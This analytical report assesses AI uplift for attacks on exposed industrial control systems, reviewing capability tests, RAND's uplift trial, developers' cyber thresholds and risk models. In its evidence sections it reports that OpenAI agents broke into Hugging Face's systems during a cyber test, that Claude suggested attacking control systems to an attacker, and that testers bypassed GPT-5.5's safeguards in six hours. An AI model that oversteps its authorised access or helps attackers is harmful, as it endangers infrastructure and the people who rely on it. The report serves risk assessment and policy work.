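An earlier set of tests used the kind of controllers that attackers had disrupted a month before. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on 1 September that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking PLCs used by water utilities and other industries. That summary describes a model helping human attackers, whereas the models in Booz Allen's tests pursued the objectives themselves. Such help is uplift only if the attackers could not have done as well without it. A day later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, described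 the situation as "not disastrous just yet".

The industrial security company Frenos also tested planning. Sabin (2026) covered the test for Axios on 21 October in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Frenos gave 10 models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach particular objectives. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which were attempts at a complete plan. The models did not attack any equipment, so a "success" was a plan that Frenos judged to be sound.

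Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, compared with 36.2% for the strongest foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the strongest US one. Frenos did not name any of the models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the three best are available to the public. It is also odd that some frontier models did worse than a model that anyone can download. Strict safeguards could explain this if Frenos counted refusals as failures. So could a poor match between the models and Frenos's simple setup, and the company's co-founder Harry Thomas said that better software might have raised the scores.

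Even the open-weight score of 36.2% is high enough to matter to a patient attacker. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 89% chance of at least one sound plan. The attacker must then recognise which plan is sound, and someone who needs a model to write the plan may be unable to do so. An expert could, but needs the help less. Uplift depends partly on this ability, which a test can't measure if the tester judges the plans.

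Frenos, like Booz Allen, has a stake in the result, since demand for its services presumably rises with concern about AI. According to Sabin's article, unexpected commands can disrupt sensitive equipment even when the attack fails, which gives the article's figures more weight for industrial systems than they would have for office IT. The harm formula assigns no harm to failed attempts. If models lead more unskilled people to attempt attacks, and those attempts disable controllers, counting only successful attacks will understate the damage.

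### RAND's trial with human participants

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) measured uplift directly in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does not sell protection against the attacks it studied. RAND ran it between September 2025 and January 2026, randomly assigning half of the 157 participants to groups with AI models and half to control groups without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered networks, operating systems and the discovery and use of software flaws, and ended with three complete attacks of different difficulty.

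Most of the estimated effects on completing an attack were too small to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

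The difference was not significant, but the trial could have missed a large effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, which would put about 39 of them in each group. If around half of them completed the easiest attack, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 percentage points. An observed gain of 18 points would then be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from zero to 40 points. To detect a true gain of 18 points four times out of five, RAND would have needed about 120 novices per group. The trial rules out very large uplift from 2025 models on the easiest attack, but not much else.

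Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it covers only participants who finished. If AI helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the gain.

Novices benefited most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout the attack. This could matter a good deal for exposed control systems because at some lift stations the first obstacle is nearly the only one, whereas a beginner who gets past the first obstacle at a well-protected company still faces many more. Onboarding uplift would then increase the share of exposed systems that are attacked, even if the models could not get anyone through a difficult intrusion.

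Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals took up time, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models' abilities and their safeguards. That is the right measure for a developer who wants to know the effect of releasing a model with safeguards, but it would underestimate the effect of the same model without them.

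Attackers can sometimes bypass the safeguards. The Decoder reported that AISI, when testing GPT-5.5, took six hours to develop a single method that bypassed them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Most people in RAND's trial were not in a position to do six hours of expert work first, but someone else could develop a method once and share it.

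### From capability to uplift

The capability tests have no comparison group, but they can still set a lower limit on uplift. Write $q$ for the chance that a model completes an attack alone, $p_0$ for the chance that a particular person completes it without the model and $p_1$ for the chance with it. A person who has the model and can switch off its safeguards could simply let it work, so $p_1$ should be at least $q$. It follows that

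$$p_1 - p_0 \ge q - p_0.$$

RAND's control group suggests that $p_0$ is close to zero for a novice facing a difficult attack, so the uplift is at least nearly as large as the model's own success rate. The newer Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A novice who had the model, knew how to run it and already had access to a similar plant's network would have raised their chance of success by roughly 30 percentage points, subject to the same uncertainty as the three successes. This conclusion is stronger than RAND's trial could support, and it comes from a test with no human participants. It applies to far fewer people, because Anthropic restricted access to the model.

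The bound is of little use for experts, because $q - p_0$ is zero or negative if they would succeed anyway. AI mainly saves them time. An expert needs perhaps 20 hours for The Last Ones, while a model can work on such a network overnight without supervision, and several copies can work on different networks at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. Estimating the uplift in the number of attacks would also require knowing how many networks the expert would have attacked without AI, and at what cost.

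The bound is equally weak for the easiest exposed controllers, where $p_0$ was already high for the July attackers. A beginner who would not have known where to start could gain more, and an uplift trial would be most useful with such beginners. RAND recommends measuring bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

The lack of active defenders in AISI's ranges matters less for a small water utility than for a bank. AISI is right that the ranges are easier to attack than a company whose security team watches for intruders, but a utility with two employees has no such team, so an undefended range may be the more realistic model of its office network. The utility does have people who can start a pump by hand, and the capability tests leave them out. A test that stops when the model reaches a controller or moves a valve therefore doesn't measure the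 effect of manual operation, the defence that worked best in Minnesota.

The comparison also changes over time. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Participants in RAND's study used models that were several generations old when the results came out in May 2026, so the small effects it found are a poor guide to the models of December. The baseline rises too. AISI found in work published in the summer that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, attackers could download a model of similar ability by about November 2026. The baseline for any newer model would then include the help attackers could get from that download.

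To measure uplift for exposed control systems, a tester could combine RAND's design with Booz Allen's equipment. Novices and experts, with and without a current model, would attack a replica of a small water system while an operator tried to keep the water flowing. Another group would use last year's open-weight model, to represent the tools attackers already have. The tester would record how many people attempted each stage and whether the water stayed within safe limits. The trial would need several hundred novices to detect a gain of 18 percentage points among them, and recruiting them would probably be harder than building the replica.

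## Safety frameworks: what AI developers' cyber thresholds measure

AI developers use tests like these to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and the largest developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's policy described one until early 2026. None of these thresholds refers to how many control systems are exposed or how well their owners protect them.

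### From a threat model to a threshold

Developers usually derive a threshold from a threat model, which sets out who might misuse an AI model, against which systems, and with what result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that counts all three companies as members, describes the steps in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

To set a cyber threshold, a developer starts from a severe harm, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. It specifies the target and the attacker's skills and resources, breaks the attack into stages, and looks for the bottleneck, the stage that stops most such attackers. The threshold describes a model that would get them past it, and the developer chooses tests that would reveal this ability.

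This method works poorly for a small town's lift station. A developer who starts from the worst outcomes may never consider it, because one flooded street is not a severe harm. The bottleneck is also hard to identify. The July attackers got in with little difficulty, and the attacker in Mexico did not at first think of attacking industrial equipment. A model that suggests the idea removes that bottleneck without doing any hacking, so a test of hacking skill would not detect the model's contribution.

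The Frontier Model Forum found that most of its members' thresholds are versions of two: the model greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out complete attacks with no human involvement. Members have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant", and their frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers. This is a serious omission for control systems, because attackers who had, or probably had, government backing caused most of the known physical damage. The Forum also leaves open how to count a little help given to many novices, which may be the uplift that matters most for thousands of weakly protected pumps.

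### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale. It could do this by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI warns in its explanation of the Critical threshold that a single actor could hack "military or industrial systems", though the threshold itself does not name industrial systems.

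OpenAI starts with automated tests that have warning scores set in advance, and may then ask experts to examine the model more closely. It tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available harness, and treats the result as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get out of the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision, so no test score is automatically decisive.

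OpenAI's models reached both levels within about seven months. In December 2025, the company was evaluating each new model as though it could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It first treated a model as High in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its upcoming model Astra. It confirmed the designation on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, two days later with its *Safety overview* (2026). The Mexican attacker used OpenAI's models between December and February, so much of that attack took place before OpenAI treated any model as High.

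The evidence OpenAI gave for the designation came from ordinary computing and involved no industrial equipment. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These results are good evidence of skill, but the threshold requires success in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI had to judge that these examples were enough. The results still matter to a utility because its office computers also run browsers and operating systems.

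A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it and strong security during development. For a Critical model, the 2025 document commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The document did not yet specify them, and OpenAI worked out many of them while Astra was already in development. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents, during a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls while the largest one stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

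The released model has extra protection against malicious users and against its own unauthorised actions. OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests, monitors its tool use, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it used the 2025 wording when it designated Astra.

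### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main safety policy no longer has a cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for new ones, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research. None of these covers cyberattacks on infrastructure. (Energy comes up only as a field in which automated research might upset the balance of power.)

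Anthropic's earlier policy described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with examples such as complex malware and extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions. The Frontier Model Forum quoted this wording on 13 February 2026, and Anthropic replaced the whole policy eleven days later. That replacement presumably removed the cyber wording, since Anthropic (2026) mentions no cyber threshold among its April and May changes.

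Anthropic still classifies cyber risks, but in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, this framework has tiers for AI-enabled cyberattacks and considers how new, persistent and automated an attack is. OpenAI has a similar second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for cyber offence.

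Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic still restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The policy allows Anthropic to take precautions beyond those it requires, but outsiders cannot use it to predict when the next model's cyber abilities will lead Anthropic to restrict access.

The policy relies heavily on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, rather than on a fixed response at each threshold. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence and the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports must cover at least the threats in the policy's table. Cyberattacks are not among them, so a report could cover attacks on water systems but does not have to.

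Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold does not mention critical infrastructure or the attacker's skill, and it sets no figure for "severe". Showing that a model has reached it would require evidence of a change in harm, which a test of the model alone cannot provide.

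### Few numbers and unclear baselines

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the thresholds of companies that had signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They quote cyber thresholds from eight developers, and only two contain a number. Magic, a small AI company, sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or "breaking critical infrastructure". It also describes a talented undergraduate who has a substantial chance of success after spending three months and $1 million on computing. Meta's threshold requires that a flaw would take a human expert team at least a month to find, on average.

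OpenAI's 2023 draft framework also included a numerical threshold, suggesting that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later removed the threshold, and Jackson and colleagues found no stated reason. In principle, an uplift trial like RAND's could have tested fairly directly whether a model met it.

A threshold with a precise number also has to define its target precisely. A tenfold fall in cost would change who could afford to break into a well-defended power company but would make almost no difference for a controller with no password, and Magic's term "critical infrastructure" covers both.

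The researchers also criticise words such as "meaningful" and "material", which companies can interpret as they like, and yes-or-no limits where a probability would be more informative. They object that many frameworks leave unclear whether the threshold applies to the model alone or to the model used by a novice or an expert. They propose a probabilistic model of risk as a partial remedy.

Their most relevant complaint for control systems is that the frameworks don't define what they compare a model with. OpenAI could have done so for cybersecurity, since its thresholds include dated comparisons for the other two of its three main risk areas. Its High threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and its thresholds for AI research use a 2024 baseline. Anthropic judges a model's help with new biological weapons against AI models from 2023. A cyber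 baseline may be harder to set because attackers' tools change so quickly, but that is also a good reason to state one.

OpenAI's general baseline is what attackers can do with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The company tracks a type of harm only if attackers could not already cause it with those tools on the same scale, with the same skills and at the same cost. It also considers the risk from other developers' models when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. Neither comparison uses a count of targets, attackers or past incidents.

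### Where exposed systems could enter

| Developer | Phrase | Missing information | Baseline for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "reasonably hardened targets" | How many reachable systems are hardened | Tools as of 2021, and other developers' models |
| Anthropic | "remaining absolute risk" | How many installations attackers can reach and damage | No fixed one; competitors' models in some decisions |
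| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm" | Targets, attacks, success rate and harm, with and without the model | None in the threshold |

One part of OpenAI's High threshold covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, which excludes many of the systems in the scans. A model that could only attack exposed controllers with no protection would not meet that part. It might meet the other part, on exploiting relevant flaws, but it is unclear whether a missing password counts as a flaw. If most of a country's pumps are exposed and unprotected, an evaluation that concentrates on hardened targets will miss the abilities that matter most there.

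In Anthropic's framework, the number of reachable installations would affect the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to the harm formula, in which additional expected harm is proportional to that number. However, its threshold does not require anyone to publish the number or the calculation.

Whether exposed systems matter at all also depends on how much harm a company is concerned with. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If attackers disrupted all 134,000 hosts in Censys's worldwide count, the damage would have to average about $1.5 million per host to reach $200 billion, which is a lot for a site such as a lift station. The AI company xAI had no cyber threshold at the time of the Berkeley study, but it defined a catastrophic event as over 100 deaths or $1 billion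 in damage. Damage would reach $1 billion at an average of only about $7,500 per host, which a few days of manual operation and a contractor's visit could plausibly cost. These averages exclude deaths and the knock-on effects of many simultaneous failures, either of which could matter more than repair bills.

### Absolute capability and added risk

OpenAI's Critical threshold measures absolute capability, which depends only on what a model can do. A model that can break into many hardened systems meets it even if attackers already have another tool that can. Google DeepMind's and Amazon's thresholds are worded to measure added risk, or how much worse things become because of the model. Amazon's requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Some thresholds combine the two measures. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can automate and whether doing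 so removes an existing bottleneck.

The case for absolute thresholds is mainly practical. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a limit on risk would address the danger more directly, but that estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply reliably. Testers can measure capability before release. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical less than four weeks after suspecting it, without having to estimate how many people would carry out attacks.

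Developers also cite their competitors as a reason to consider added risk. OpenAI argues that if another company releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the baseline risk rises and OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less of the harm. It may then relax them, but only if it rigorously confirms the competitor's release, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the competitor.

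Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy. It had previously promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it also favours a company that wants to keep releasing models.

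Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model with earlier AI systems can make a steadily growing danger look acceptable. If each new model raised expected harm by 10% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after seven the harm would have nearly doubled. A fixed baseline like SaferAI's would show the whole increase. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to still report the absolute risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must also be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

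For exposed control systems, comparing a model with its competitors would miss any danger that all the leading models share, such as helping a novice disrupt an unprotected pump. A threshold that measures added harm against a fixed baseline could detect that danger, but a developer would need figures on past attacks that public incident reports do not provide.

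## Risk models: what the exposure count implies for a threshold

A risk model estimates how much harm a given ability would cause, which most safety frameworks don't do. Researchers have published several for cyberattacks, based on probabilities, attackers' costs or dollars of damage. None starts from a count of exposed systems, but the four-factor formula can show what such a count adds.

### Bayesian networks

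Jackson and colleagues want to replace yes-or-no thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of the variables that affect a risk and how they influence one another. Each variable is a node with a few possible states and a probability for each. For example, a node for the quality of the malware a model writes might have "expert-level" as one of its states. Arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it. A node with no incoming arrows gets its probabilities from data or expert judgement. Every other node has a table giving its probabilities for each combination of states in the nodes that point to it.

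The last node is the threshold, with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. Once the tables are complete, software calculates how likely each state is. When a new test result changes one node, the software updates the rest of the network. Experts supply estimates where data are missing, and a more confident expert's estimate counts as if it came from a larger sample.

The difficult step is turning a test result into a probability, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for this. A model that finishes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts does not necessarily have a 30% chance against a real plant, so someone has to choose a figure, and the final answer depends on that choice. They also say that statistics can't settle how much risk is intolerable, which is for society to decide.

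Their worked case is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or get into a network. The nodes cover both the attack, such as how well the AI writes and how credible the message is, and the defence, such as how often a filter catches the message. The outcome is whether an employee opens the email. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model used as a filter caught 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If the filter worked equally well on the AI system's messages, only about 1.5% of them would get past it and lead to a click, a reduction that a capability test of the attacking model would not measure.

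The Bayesian network in the phishing case is an illustration, and a working version for control systems would have much less data to draw on. One industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in one quarter of 2025, while the public record of attacks on exposed controllers consists of a few campaigns. Jackson and colleagues reply that engineers already use Bayesian networks to model rare accidents, including ship collisions and chemical plant failures that spread from unit to unit.

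The chemical plant example is relevant to towns that share a contractor, which the harm formula treats as separate cases. Suppose one system integrator set up the controllers in ten towns, and there is a 30% chance that it left them all without passwords. Each town then has an 80% chance of compromise if it did and a 5% chance if it did not. (All these numbers are invented.) The average chance per town is

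$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.275.$$

If the towns were independent, the chance that attackers compromised eight or more of them would be about 1 in 1,200. With the integrator as a shared node in the network, it is about 1 in 5, although the expected number of compromised towns is 2.75 either way. Learning of a first compromise raises the estimated chance that the integrator left out the passwords from 30% to 87%, and each remaining town's estimated risk from 27.5% to 70%.

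### Which stages of an attack are expensive

Rodriguez and colleagues look at what an attack costs the attacker, because they expect AI to be most dangerous where it makes an expensive stage cheap. They compare their method to how economists measure inflation, by pricing the same basket of goods each year. For their basket, they chose seven typical kinds of cyberattack with the help of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks.

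"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" identifies the stages where attackers most often get stuck in each kind of attack. It considers how much time, effort and specialist knowledge each stage requires, and how difficult the stage is to repeat against many targets. Its tests are designed to measure how much a model reduces these demands. In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the hardest 12. That result is far out of date, but evaluators can apply the method to any later model.

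The basket covers ordinary computing, such as phishing and attacks on websites, and includes no exposed controllers. For a lift station, the same four measures of difficulty give different results depending on the attacker's goal. Stopping a pump was already easy in July 2026, when attackers targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems in about two days. Causing lasting damage is hard by all four measures. Dragos estimated that a working version of the desalination malware ZionSiphon would need months of research, and an attacker would have to repeat much of that research for a different plant. An AI model that reduced those months to days would remove a bottleneck.

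Rodriguez and colleagues also found that evaluations pay too little attention to how well a model avoids detection. This gap matters less at a utility without a security team. We also can't infer from the low cost of an attack how many people will attempt one, so we can use this analysis to identify what to test but not to estimate the expected harm.

### A threshold in dollars

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does estimate the harm. It uses essentially the same formula as Murray and colleagues, with another multiplier for how widely the developer releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model.

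One risk calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. It finds that the developer of an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to limit effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that full public access would add about $67 billion a year. The inputs are meant to be illustrative, and the uncertainty is large, since the $500 billion estimate alone has a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

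Two of their assumptions fit control systems poorly. They hold the harm per successful attack fixed, so the calculation omits the added harm when an attacker who would previously have locked an operator out of a screen can now damage the pump. They also assume that AI raises the chance of success only for the lower three of their five levels of attacker. The infrastructure scenarios they take from SaferAI's work are in the top two levels, so they assume AI increases the number of attacks in those scenarios but not the chance that each one succeeds.

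The threshold Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would reach the lowest level once it could complete all 32 steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network within 100 million tokens. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one lucky run is still enough, since one success in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would take three successes in ten, which Mythos Preview achieved in April 2026. The simulated network has no control equipment, so the threshold only tests whether a model can get through an office network.

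### A worked example

The following example is illustrative. Take 1,900 reachable installations, the rough estimate for one manufacturer's exposed US controllers after correcting for duplicate hosts. Suppose attackers try 100 of them in a month and succeed 80% of the time, and count the average harm from a success as one unit. The expected harm is

$$1{,}900 \times \frac{100}{1{,}900} \times 0.8 \times 1 = 80 \text{ units}.$$

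| Change | Installations attacked | Chance of success | Average harm per success | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80% | 1 | 80 |
| Every attack succeeds | 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| Attackers try every installation | 1,900 | 80% | 1 | 1,520 |
| Both of these | 1,900 | 100% | 1 | 1,900 |
| One success in 20 does 100 times the usual harm | 100 | 80% | 5.95 | 476 |

About 5.3% of the installations have been attacked, so the number attacked can rise 19-fold before attackers have tried every one. If 80% of attacks now succeed, the chance of success can rise only 1.25-fold before it reaches 100%. The 80% is a guess, because public reports don't give a success rate. But the number of attacks has more room to grow than the chance of success as long as more than 5.3% of attacks succeed.

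The formula sets no upper limit on harm per success. The harm to a real town is limited, but a few severe cases are enough to change the total. In the last row, four of the 80 successful attacks do 100 times the usual harm, which raises the total almost sixfold with no increase in attacks or successes. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to be skewed in this way and warn that their method, which relies on experts' estimates of averages, may not capture the extremes.

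The 100 attacked installations are a different count from the more than 100 water systems that CISA said attackers had targeted in July 2026. CISA didn't define what it counted as a system, and the 1,900 installations, which all have one manufacturer's controllers, can belong to any industry. Nobody knows how far the two groups overlap, so dividing CISA's count by 1,900 does not give the share of installations attacked. The ceiling would be lower if attackers wanted only water systems. If a third of the 1,900 installations belonged to water utilities, for example, attacks could rise at most about sixfold.

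Murray and colleagues also give some reasons to doubt that attacks would approach the ceiling. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of uplift in any of their nine risk models. The estimates took into account that frequent attacks attract the police and require more equipment. But language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine risk models. In the one case where humans also made estimates, the language models' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. Attacks can also increase because more people take part, which Murray and colleagues count separately.

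### What to measure for weakly protected systems

For exposed controllers with little protection, evaluations should focus more on the volume and severity of attacks than on whether a model can get in. Most published tests instead give a model one network and record how far it gets, which is informative only if getting in is difficult.

To test volume, a tester would give one person a model and many different simulated sites, then record how many sites the person disrupted in a day and how much money and attention each one took. The number of new people who would attempt an attack is harder to test in advance. After release, a developer can check its own records for signs of new attackers, such as a rise in the number of accounts whose owners seem to be planning attacks on control equipment. By then, though, it may be too late to withdraw the model, and the developer of a model that anyone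 can download won't have such records.

A test of severity would cover the water supply as well as the controller. It would measure whether pressure and treatment stay within safe limits, how soon the operators notice a problem, and how long they need to restore service by hand. An attack that ends before a town's tank runs dry does much less harm than one that lasts longer, even if a capability test would count both as successes.

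A threshold could combine the number of sites disrupted with the length of the outages. For example, a developer might strengthen its safeguards if a beginner with the new model could disrupt ten times as many simulated sites in a day as a beginner with last year's best downloadable model, or could cause outages that outlast a typical town's stored water. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but outsiders could check the result. A high count of open controllers, most of which have not been attacked, would then be a reason to tolerate more skill at getting past passwords but less help with attacking many sites.

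### Whether intent or skill is the limit

One objection is that exposed controllers were reachable for years with little known damage. Disrupting the unprotected ones took hardly any skill, so a lack of skill can't explain why so few people did it. Most people who could have done it presumably had no motive. There is little money in stopping a small town's lift station, and the known campaigns seem to have been political. If lack of motive is what limits attacks, an AI model that supplies skill will add few of them, and the 19-fold ceiling has little practical importance.

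One reply is that some people did attack, but their lack of specialist knowledge limited the harm. The best-known result of the 2023 campaign was a political message on a screen. A state-backed group defeated the safety limits of a process at one US victim in 2026, but few attackers understand a process well enough to do that.

These arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the formula. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack a water system. If 500 of them can already stop a pump at an open controller, AI can at most double that number. If only ten can cause lasting damage, AI could raise that number a hundredfold. A shortage of willing attackers limits the number of attacks, while a shortage of knowledge limits their severity. The history of exposed controllers is therefore a better argument against worrying that AI will cause more attacks than against worrying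 that it will cause worse ones.

*SoK*, an August 2026 review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, supports part of this reply. It concludes that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs, but that attackers still need access to the target, a way to check that their methods work, and operational judgement. Getting access to an open controller takes almost no effort, but the other two requirements remain, and they matter most to an attacker who wants to do lasting damage. ZionSiphon's author apparently met neither. In October, Booz Allen reported that AI models could navigate industrial systems they had not seen before, so the need for human expertise may already be falling.

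Intent can also change. In Mexico, the idea of attacking control systems came from Claude. A war can change intent much faster, and for many more people. A developer that sets a threshold in a quiet year can't assume attackers will stay uninterested for as long as the model is available.

### Protected plants

Another objection is that exposed sites may be the least important ones. A large plant can afford gateways and people to watch them, so the exposed equipment probably belongs mostly to small sites. Scans can't confirm this, but the difference in scale could be very large. In the larger of Murray and colleagues' two infrastructure scenarios, about a million electricity customers lose power. Braham, Minnesota, has about 1,700 residents, so nearly 600 towns of its size would have to lose their water to affect as many people, even if each electricity customer were only one person.

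The arithmetic of the worked example reverses for a protected plant. If 1% of attacks succeed, the chance of success can rise up to 100-fold, so an evaluation should measure the ability to get in. A threshold based only on exposed lift stations could miss a model that raised the chance of success at a protected plant from 1% to 30%. Developers therefore need separate tests for weakly and strongly protected systems, and a model that reaches the threshold on either should get stronger safeguards.

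Murray and colleagues cover only well-protected systems. In both of their infrastructure scenarios, highly capable, state-level attackers enter an electricity company through its office network. They exclude hobby hackers on the assumption that such people are generally unable to attack critical infrastructure, which is reasonable for a regional power grid but doubtful for a pump with no password.

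The results for protected infrastructure are mixed. As AI improved, the estimated number of attackers grew more for the large electricity company than for the small one, but the estimated number of successful attacks grew less. These estimates came from language models playing the role of experts, so they are weak evidence about which additional targets AI will let attackers compromise.

They also describe a problem with measuring uplift against targets that a group has never attacked. If no amateur has attacked a certain kind of plant, the baseline is zero, so the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is undefined. A developer would have to estimate the number of new attacks directly, with no past attacks as a guide. For protected plants, the added harm is therefore a more useful measure than the ratio, but it is also harder to estimate.

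### A baseline that already includes AI

Any of these calculations that measure uplift against a world without AI need figures for that world, and recent incidents can no longer provide them. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Incidents since then include attacks with and without AI, and investigators often can't tell them apart.

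Suppose there would be 50 attacks a month without AI, 100 with the models attackers have now, and 150 with a new one. The new model would raise attacks by half from the current level in the incident record, to three times the level without AI. Only the current level can be observed. The level without AI has to be estimated from older data, which don't reflect later changes unrelated to AI, such as a war.

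Anterola and colleagues face this problem too. Their baseline without AI is the $500 billion estimate, which dates from early 2026 and probably includes some AI-assisted crimes. If AI accounted for a tenth of the total, the true baseline would be $450 billion, and their estimate of the added harm would be about 11% too high. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the $500 billion estimate. For control systems, the error could be much larger because there are so few campaigns that misclassifying one could substantially change the baseline.

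Controlled trials can still measure what people achieve without AI, since the researchers decide who gets a model, but they can't measure how many people would attack a real town. For that, a Bayesian network has an advantage over a simple count, because no one has to decide whether each campaign would have happened without AI. A node could instead hold the probability that it would not have. If that probability were 10% for the attacks of July 2026, CISA's 100 targeted systems would add 90 to the AI-free baseline, and if it were 50%, they would add 50.

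## Remediation records: how fast exposed systems are removed

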